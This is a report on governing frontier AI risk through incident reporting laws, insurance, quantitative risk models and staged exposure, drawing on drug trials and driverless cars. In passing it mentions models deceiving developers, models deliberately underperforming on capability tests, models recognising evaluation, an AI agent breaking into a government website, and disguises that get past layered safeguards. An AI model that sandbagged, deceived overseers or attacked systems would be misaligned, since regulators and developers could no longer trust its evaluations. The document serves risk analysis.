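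The aviation model has also failed in rail, where the US regulator set up a similar system, again with NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim expect some of the same difficulty with AI. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their staff have almost no unions to help run such a scheme. Harms from a general-purpose model also occur across many industries rather than within one, as in aviation.

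Lawsuits are another obstacle. McGregor points out that plaintiffs could use a company's honest account of what its AI did wrong as evidence against it. In March 2026 a jury held Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar cases were pending. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. That could make each company's products safer, but nobody outside the company would learn from its incidents. He advises governments to start with security breaches, which companies are already used to reporting.

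The best argument for confidentiality is that most reports wouldn't be made without it. The strongest objections are that victims and the public have a right to know who harmed them, and that investigators can't put further questions to an anonymous source. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting, and having an independent agency investigate serious cases. A sensible division would be to make companies report serious harm under their own names, and to let their staff report near misses in confidence to an agency that can't fine them.

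### What developers must report in late 2026

The new laws require companies to report serious incidents but few near misses.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, less for the worst cases | Probably December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
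| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Due in January 2027 |

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and medical devices, and was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay probably suspends Article 73 in practice too. Article 55 is a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and it matters more for frontier AI.

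California's law covers deaths and injuries that result from the loss of control or theft of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a website and hurts nobody would usually fall outside the law, as would nearly all the deepfakes in the AI Incident Database. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. For now, these laws add little to the public data on AI harm.

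### What insurers will cover

An insurer has to price AI harm whether or not the data are good. The industry usually uses nine criteria to judge whether it can insure a risk. Losses should occur randomly and independently, and often enough to estimate. The average loss and the largest possible loss should be bearable. The customer shouldn't know much more about the danger than the insurer does. The price and the limits on cover should suit both sides, and the cover should be lawful and consistent with public policy. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 finding by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria and strains five more.

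Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude injury, property damage and some other harms caused by generative AI. Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard insurance forms, wrote the clauses. More than 80% of US property and casualty policies use ISO's forms, but RAND had no data on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. The insurer Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion that would deny cover even to an executive whom shareholders sue for exaggerating what the company's AI can do.

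Other insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re insures developers and users against poor performance, false outputs, bias and breaches of privacy or copyright. AXA XL covers poisoned training data and violations of the EU's AI Act. Coalition covers security failures and payments made by someone deceived by a deepfake. Two specialist firms, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sell stand-alone AI policies.

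RAND found that the largest group of insurers had policies that don't mention AI, so a customer may be covered, but only after a dispute over wording that wasn't written with AI in mind. Broad exclusions can also be unclear, because AI is now part of so many products that it may be hard to say which losses it caused. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that such exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

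### When every customer uses the same model

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI. It will pay $10 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $21 million less than once in 1,000 years.

Now suppose half of each company's risk comes from a failure in a model they all use. The average is still about $10 million, but once in 200 years all 1,000 companies will claim together and the insurer will owe $1 billion. Adding customers makes the total steadier relative to the premiums when losses are independent, but it increases the loss from a shared failure.

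A count of past incidents can't reveal this danger, since the two cases look alike in most years. Insurers could limit it by spreading their customers across several models. With four models that fail independently, a failure would cost $250 million and happen about once in 50 years. But RAND describes universal attacks, which exploit the same weakness in many AI systems at once, so different models may still fail together. It also describes a legal version, in which a single ruling makes a common practice unlawful for many companies on the same day.

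### Pricing the risk or refusing it

Supporters of AI insurance point out that cyber insurance grew long before insurers had many claims to study. Those insurers instead examined each customer's exposure, imagined attacks in detail and built catastrophe models. AI insurers could do the same, and charge less to companies that take precautions. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that such a market is emerging, and that exclusions by some insurers create openings for others. Trout works for AIUC, which sells this insurance, but says he finished the research before joining and without the company's funding. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. It also warns that AI agents' abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability, and that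 it will be hard for claims data to keep up.

Allen argues that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing cover. Many businesses can't do things they can't insure, so excluding AI from a policy may work like a ban, but it gives no guidance on making AI safer. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described growing interest in these exclusions. Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She also says standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents, so insurers may not be able to reuse the checks they developed for cyber risk. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, which gives her a reason to stress how little evidence they have.

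Both sides may be right about different losses. Insurers should be able to price common and moderate losses, such as those from false outputs or deepfake payment fraud, as claims accumulate. But premiums can't fully reflect the largest losses, because every policy has a limit. Suppose an AI developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and its policy pays at most $100 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $100,000. If the developer halves that chance, the expected harm falls by $5 million a year and the insurer's expected payment by only $50,000, so the insurer can't offer a discount large enough to pay for serious precautions.

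Some supporters therefore want the law to require cover for catastrophic harm, perhaps through a mutual insurer that AI developers would jointly own. Each member would have a reason to watch the others, and would know more about their technology than an ordinary insurer does. But a mutual can pay out only what its members and reinsurers can afford. Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company's insurance had already failed to cover all of its copyright settlement.

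## Quantitative risk models for frontier AI

Before releasing a new model, a developer has to judge the likelihood of disasters that have never happened, which an insurer could refuse to cover. Most developers rely on tests of what the model can do, and their safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares these thresholds. Google's applies to a model that gives attackers "sufficient uplift", but doesn't specify how much help is sufficient. The start-up Magic's is more specific and includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs. Neither threshold gives the chance of an attack or the damage it would do.

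In 2023 Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten risk-assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries and suggested how AI companies could use them. One was the Delphi technique, in which experts make estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates. The review was an early step towards later models that try to calculate the risk.

### From a test score to an annual loss

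*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed of these methods, developed at SaferAI, a French non-profit.

The analyst starts by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks this gave 560 combinations, far too many to model, so Murray and colleagues looked for realistic ones that had often happened before and in which AI was likely to help.

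The analyst then splits the scenario into parts that someone can estimate. These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing each necessary step, and the damage from a successful attack. Suppose 20 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year at an invented attack with three steps. They complete the first step 50% of the time, the second 40% of the time if the first has worked, and the third 10% of the time if both have worked. The expected number of successes is:

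200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 4 a year

If each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected loss is $4 million a year. This baseline describes attackers who get no useful help from AI. The analyst estimates it from existing data, such as incident reports and case studies, and a specialist checks it. Murray and colleagues tested one such specialist by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three.

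There is hardly any data on how much AI changes each step, so the method relies on expert estimates and test scores. The analyst ranks a test's tasks by difficulty and picks about five. For each task, the experts imagine a model that reliably solves that task and easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. They estimate the chance that a criminal group with this model would complete a given step. The analyst uses these estimates to plot a curve of probability against test score, and can then read off the probability for a new model without asking the experts again.

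Suppose the experts think that a model with a certain score would double the chance of completing the last step:

200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 a year

The expected loss rises to $8 million, and the extra $4 million is the AI model's *uplift*. Splitting the attack into steps also shows where an AI model's help would matter most. Making the first step certain to succeed would also result in eight successful attacks, but making the last step certain would result in 40. Defenders therefore have most to gain from keeping the last step hard.

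Experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They answer in two rounds, as in the Delphi technique. The analyst fits a probability distribution to each final answer and joins them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities affect which others. If there are two independent routes to the same goal, with chances P₁ and P₂, the network combines them like this:

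1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)

A computer then simulates the annual loss many times, drawing values from these distributions much as banks' frequency-severity models do. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so it never combines one person's optimism about the number of attackers with another's pessimism about their skill.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measured AI ability with Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

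The researchers invited 43 security specialists, and nine took part. They estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom. That scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by giving the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles and asking it the same kinds of question. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

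With the best AI models of October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They were higher still for an imagined model that could solve every task in both tests. The largest increase from the 2025 models was in amateur phishing, but otherwise AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The increase came mainly from a higher chance of success in some scenarios, and from more attackers or greater damage in others.

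In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by states and ransom attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts thought current tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as damage, they used a distribution with this average:

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

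Suppose the best guess for the baseline damage is $1 million, with a range from zero to $20 million and an average of $4 million. A simulated expert then raises the best guess to $1.1 million but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $3 million. The average falls to about $1.3 million, even though the expert thinks AI makes the typical attack worse. The simulated experts often narrowed the range in this way, so the two reductions are weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful.

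The researchers compared human and simulated experts on the only scenario that both had estimated. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but those for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were as much as 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total loss was in places more than ten times the simulated one. If the humans were right, the figures for the other eight scenarios may be much too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

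### Bands instead of single numbers

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the methods that nuclear engineers developed for the Reactor Safety Study and its successors. They argue that precise probabilities cannot be estimated for harms with little or no history. In their method, assessors instead place each scenario in a broad band of likelihood and one of six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic.

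Murray and colleagues choose scenarios by starting from known kinds of attack, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues work through a long list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access. Assessors ask how each item might lead to harm, and also work backwards from possible harms to what could enable them. The list covers harm from competence, such as skill at hacking, and from incompetence, such as bad advice in a hospital. If assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning and choose the highest estimate that still seems reasonable.

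A search like this is more likely to find an unprecedented danger, though Murray and colleagues think the number of scenarios could be overwhelming. Bands also make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, but they can hide important changes. For example, four and eight successful attacks a year would both fall in a band from one to ten, so the assessment might not change if an AI model doubled the losses or a safeguard halved them.

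Jackson and colleagues propose a third approach for deciding whether an AI model has crossed a risk threshold. They also use a Bayesian network, but it represents attackers, defences and AI abilities in general instead of the steps of one attack. The network can combine many kinds of evidence, and analysts can update it with new test results. However, the number of probabilities it needs grows quickly. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

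### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All these methods need evidence about how much a capable model helps a person do something in the real world, which researchers can sometimes get by experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. AI models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, which raised the fear that they could teach a novice to make a dangerous virus.

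The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, working alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

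Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

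The result was very different in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested similar skills on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. But an analyst who applied the multiplier from the computer tasks to laboratory work would have chosen a figure well above the top of Hong and colleagues' range.

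The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. With so few people finishing, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had. If a similar trial gave the same multiplier for the last step of the invented cyberattack, the estimate would be 5.7 successes a year, with a range from 3 to 10.5. Even a careful experiment would therefore leave it unclear whether AI had made the attacks more frequent.

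Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and people have since had more practice at using AI. The tasks were easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. But a trained biologist can ask better questions and spot wrong answers, and so may gain more from AI than a novice does. A risk model would need a separate estimate for trained biologists.

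### Are the experts any good?

An expert is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The trial gave a rare chance to compare expert judgment about AI risk with a result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) to predict the outcome. Hong and colleagues report a forecast that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks.

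The forecast for the AI group was far too high. If the true rate had been 27%, about 21 people should have finished, and the chance of four or fewer would have been around one in a million. The forecast for the other group was also too high, but chance could explain that error. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial can't rule this out, since its range for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62. This matters for the SaferAI method, which takes its baseline from past data where possible, because experts who predict success rates poorly might still predict reasonably well how much AI helps. One small trial can't establish that they do.

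The cyber study's estimates have no observed result to be compared with, so Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some took much more account of disagreement than others. One expert gave an estimate only a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. This check measures consistency rather than accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong in the same direction.

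Simulated experts are much cheaper than human experts, and a developer could use them to model hundreds of scenarios. But their answers reflect their training data, and they are the same kind of system whose danger they are supposed to judge. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise this problem of circularity in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which is based on a workshop with 22 specialists. As models get better at recognising when they are being assessed, their estimates may become biased in ways that are hard to detect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that even the use of human experts for frontier AI remains "underexplored".

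### Steps that improve together

Multiplying the chances of the steps is correct if each chance is estimated assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded, which is how Murray and colleagues phrase the question. But uncertainty about AI can affect several steps at once. A model that is unexpectedly good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so an analyst who has underestimated the chance of one step has probably underestimated the others.

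Suppose that, for each step of the invented attack, a new model is equally likely to double the probability of completing it or to have no effect. If the probability doubles for all three steps, there will be 32 successful attacks a year.

| How the effects are related | Chance of 32 successes | Average successes |
|---|---|---|
| Each step changes independently | 1 in 8 | 13.5 |
| All three steps change together | 1 in 2 | 18 |

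The SaferAI simulation accounts for some of the links between quantities, because the estimates depend on test scores and each run uses a single expert. But it draws each value from that expert's answers separately. Including every link would require many more estimates, because five quantities have ten pairs that might be related and ten quantities have 45, according to the workshop paper.

The number of attempts may also depend on the chance of success. If doubling the chance that the last step succeeds attracts 50% more attempts, the hypothetical attack succeeds 12 times a year instead of eight. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out this effect.

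An error in the tests would affect every scenario. Developers may not try hard enough to find out what a model can do, or the model may deliberately underperform. Either would make all the estimates too low. Murray and colleagues did not include this possibility, but they expect that it would outweigh any other source of uncertainty.

### Attacks that the model leaves out

Engineers who use Bayesian networks usually add a "leak" term, a small probability that the outcome happens by a route the network leaves out. SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity. In the invented example, an omitted route that worked in 0.5% of attempts would add about one success a year, an increase of a quarter over the baseline.

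New kinds of attack are a larger problem. The method estimates how much AI increases something that already happens, so it is of little use for an attack that nobody has tried. If the baseline is zero attempts a year, any multiple of it is also zero. An analyst would have to guess the new number directly, without past cases to start from.

Murray and colleagues accept that they favoured familiar scenarios, but argue that entirely new ones would be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. All nine of their scenarios have human attackers. The OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026, about six months after they published. This shows how soon a type of attacker missing from the models could appear, although one break-in doesn't show that such events cause much of the total loss.

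Workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, because they cover only part of the danger. That is probably true of the total, but the estimate for any one scenario may be too high. SaferAI assumed that attackers could get round every safeguard on the AI model and that defenders would not improve their methods, and both assumptions raise the estimates. A developer therefore can't correct the total just by adding a margin for missing scenarios.

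### The value of a rough number

The best argument for using numbers is that they expose assumptions. Critics have little to check when a developer says that its model "significantly" helps attackers, but if the developer says that the model doubles the chance of the last step, a specialist can dispute the figure, propose another and recalculate the total. They may disagree about only one step, which researchers could study in an experiment. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for revising the estimate as new results arrive.

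Numbers also make some claims testable. One SaferAI model predicts that criminal groups will each launch many more ransom attacks once AI can solve every task in BountyBench. The predicted increase is large enough for security companies to notice, so if it does not appear then, something in the model is wrong. An increase would be weaker evidence that the model is right, because AI, attackers and defences all change at the same time.

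Regulators also need numbers to apply a limit on harm. US aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks, which it defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

The main objection to quantitative risk models is false precision. An estimate with many inputs looks rigorous, but the errors in those inputs multiply. Suppose a loss is the product of five quantities, and each could be three times too high or too low. In the worst case, the result is wrong by a factor of 243. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the result is still uncertain by a factor of about 12 in either direction. Splitting an attack into more steps can make this worse, because each extra step needs another estimate. It may also lead different experts to imagine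 different attacks, so that their combined answers don't describe any one attack.

Some conclusions hold despite errors of this size. A safeguard that halves the chance of one essential step prevents half the losses in that scenario, whether the baseline is four attacks a year or 400. Two risk models can therefore give different totals and still support buying the same safeguard first. But the same errors could invalidate a claim that annual losses will stay below a fixed limit. Current models are much better suited to comparing safeguards than to showing that an AI system is safe enough to release.

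Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models of the same risk and comparing them, as weather forecasters do. Agreement between models with different assumptions would be a reason for more confidence, and disagreement would show which assumptions matter. But the organisers of the combined COVID-19 forecast could check every model against weekly death counts. Without such a record, an analyst has little basis for trusting one AI risk model over another and can't tell whether all the models share the same mistake.

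### What European and US regulators ask for

According to the workshop paper, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories that develop the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks. Measure 3.3 also calls on them to model those risks with "state of the art" methods. The code lists four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

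The code does not define "state of the art", and specialists don't agree on what it would mean. One company might submit a simulation with hundreds of estimates, and another a written account of how an attack could unfold. A regulator would have no settled standard for judging either. SaferAI has tested its method in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss of control has no obvious baseline, because the harm could not happen without AI.

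US bank regulators have more experience judging models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It is not binding and is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and simpler forms of AI.

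The guidance describes validation as examining whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it as conditions change. A bank could still apply much of this to an AI system that answers customers' questions. Staff can check a sample of answers against the correct ones, and repeat the check whenever the supplier updates the system. Reviewing the design is harder, since nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches an answer. For the models it covers, the guidance allows reviewers to compare a model with other models instead, and a bank could do the same with its AI system.

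Reviewers can read the assumptions of risk models like SaferAI's, question every probability and find out which ones affect the result most. They can also monitor the models, replacing a test that has become too easy or adding a new type of attacker. But they can't compare the models' estimates of catastrophic loss with actual catastrophes, because there have been none. The Federal Reserve considers such comparisons useful for judging models that rely heavily on expert opinion, as these do.

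Researchers can still check some parts of these models. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks, then compare the predictions with the results. A series of such trials would show whether the experts' multipliers are generally too high or too low, at least for the steps that researchers can safely test. Nobody can run a realistic trial of the most capable state hackers, so some estimates for the most serious attacks would remain unchecked.

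## Staged exposure and safety margins

When nobody can estimate a risk well, it may still be possible to limit the harm a mistake can do. A drug company gives a new substance to a few people at a low dose and waits before giving higher doses to more people. Engineers build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest traffic they expect, or put a strong wall around a reactor. These methods don't require a complete list of possible failures, but each relies on an assumption about how harm grows or spreads.

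### What each phase of a drug trial can detect

Phase 1 usually tests a drug's safety on 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it so researchers can see whether it works and at what dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in several hundred to 3,000 patients. The table applies the exact form of the rule of three to invented trials of typical size.

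| Stage | People who take the drug | Lowest risk with a 95% chance of causing at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| One dose group in phase 1 | 6 | 39% |
| All of phase 1 | 50 | 6% |
| Phase 2 | 200 | 1.5% |
| Phase 3 | 2,000 | 0.15% |

Testing a dose on six people reliably reveals only harms that affect a large share of people. Such a small test is still useful because researchers raise the dose from one group to the next and need to catch a dose that harms most people before hundreds take it.

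Stopping rules state in advance which results will end a trial or keep the dose from rising. Many early cancer trials use a simple one. Three patients take a dose, and if none has a severe reaction, the next three take a higher one. If one reacts, three more take the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them reacts. If two react, the dose goes no higher. When a dose causes severe reactions in a share p of patients, the chance of moving up is:

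(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

That is 91% if p is 10%, 49% if p is 30%, and 17% if p is 50%. The rule usually stops at very dangerous doses, but it often lets moderately dangerous ones through.

### The TGN1412 trial

The company TeGenero hoped its antibody TGN1412 would treat autoimmune diseases and a cancer of the immune system by stimulating immune cells called T cells. A contractor, Parexel, first gave it to people in London on 13 March 2006. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as large (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*).

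The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) records that the first infusion began at 8 a.m. and the sixth at 9 a.m. Symptoms began within one to two hours, and by midnight all six men who had received the drug needed intensive care. The drug had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of the signalling molecules that cause inflammation.

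The type of harm had been foreseen, but not its severity. A letter to the ethics committee on TeGenero's notepaper had described the risk of such a reaction as low but impossible to exclude completely. The monkeys had also shown a moderate rise in cytokines without falling ill. An expert group set up by the British government concluded that the animal tests had met the rules but "did not predict a safe dose", according to Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* (2007). *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of dose prediction, attributes the failure to a species difference, in that the drug's target is not found on all the same T cells in monkeys as in people.

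Better timing would have limited the damage even if everyone had still misjudged the drug. The number of people exposed before anyone notices a harm is roughly:

people who start per hour × hours until the harm appears

The researchers infused about six people an hour, and harm took an hour to appear, so about six people were exposed before the first reaction. If the researchers had waited two hours after each infusion, they would probably have harmed one man instead of six. Waiting only after the first infusion would have protected the others less reliably, because the first volunteer had a one in four chance of receiving the placebo.

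The expert group recommended that in similar trials researchers give the first dose to one person and leave enough time for reactions to develop, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. The Royal Statistical Society also wanted researchers to justify the interval between volunteers and to say how long laboratory results would take. A stopping rule can't work if the next person receives the drug before the results arrive.

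The other main change concerned the first dose. Many drugs work by binding to a target on cells. If C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the targets, the share it occupies is:

C/(C + K)

Suppose animals tolerate a dose that brings the drug's concentration, C, to 5,000 times K, the concentration that occupies half the targets. At that dose, the drug occupies practically every target. Dividing the dose by 500 reduces C to 10 times K, but the drug still occupies 91% of the targets. Reducing occupancy to 10% would require dividing the original dose by 45,000. A 500-fold margin therefore gives almost no protection if human cells react to the drug more strongly than animal cells do.

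EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human* trials lists three possible starting doses: the highest dose that did animals no harm, the dose expected to be pharmacologically active in people, and the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect. The choice depends on how uncertain the company is about the drug's target and how well the animals represent people. Companies then generally apply further safety factors, for instance because the substance is new. The agency accepts that a very low dose may be inappropriate for seriously ill patients, since it might not benefit them.

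### A harm that took 13 weeks

Waiting between patients protects later patients only if the harm appears during the wait. According to Attarwala, fialuridine, an antiviral drug for hepatitis B, had caused no toxic reactions in several animal species at doses 100 times higher than people received. In a pilot study, 43 patients then took it for two or four weeks, and the first examination of the results showed no liver damage.

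In the 13th week of the phase 2 trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers stopped the trial, but seven more patients fell ill after they stopped taking the drug. Five of them died and the other two needed liver transplants. The stopping rule worked as intended, but the drug had already done the damage. To protect these patients, the researchers would have had to give a few people the drug for several months before enrolling the rest.

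Animal tests of the same length might have helped, because the earlier tests were too short to reveal the harm. When researchers later gave the drug to woodchucks infected with a similar virus, the animals began to lose weight and show cell damage in the 12th week.

### What margins, containment and layers assume

A safety margin assumes that less exposure means less harm. The uncertainty factors for chemicals depend on this assumption, as did the starting dose in the TGN1412 drug trial. A margin also has to apply to the quantity that causes the harm. CFCs damaged the ozone layer through their total emissions, so a limit on their concentration in a kitchen would not have prevented the damage.

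Containment requires engineers to know what must stay inside and how it could get out. The containment building at Three Mile Island worked because radiation had to pass through its walls to escape, whatever had damaged the reactor. AI developers can similarly test an agent on a computer with no internet connection. The agent can't break into a website from there, but it could still hide a flaw in a program that someone later runs elsewhere.

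Layers of protection, like a reactor's emergency pumps, help most if they fail independently. The drug TGN1412 had passed animal tests and reviews by the medicines regulator and an ethics committee. But both reviews relied on much the same evidence from TeGenero, and official advice allowed ethics committees to leave drug safety largely to the regulator. The mistaken belief that monkeys were a good guide to how humans would react could therefore go undetected at every layer.

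Shared weaknesses matter even more when people look for them. Suppose an AI service has three safeguards: training the model to refuse, a filter on its answers, and a check for suspicious accounts. Each misses 10% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, one request in 1,000 gets past all three. If half of each safeguard's misses come from a disguise that works against all three, about one in 20 gets past. Attackers who discover that disguise will use it every time.

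### Counting miles instead of patients

Driverless cars are a good test of staged exposure because companies can count the miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If C is the confidence level and R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the distance is:

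n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R) = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 self-driving cars running day and night at 25 mph would need to drive for 12.5 years without a death to show that it matches human drivers on fatalities. If the cars' death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

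By the end of June 2026, cars operated by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, also did a study, which it summarised in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

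| Source | Miles | Type of crash | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Any injury | 81% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 68% fewer |

Waymo's figure for serious crashes is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. The two sources agree closely on injuries, but they are not fully independent because IIHS had to rely on Waymo for mileage data. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

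Until a rule change in June 2025, companies had to report even trivial driverless crashes, while human drivers leave about half of theirs unreported. To account for this difference, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Those judgments are subjective, and the researchers warn that reading every description will become impractical as fleets grow.

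### Which human drivers to compare with

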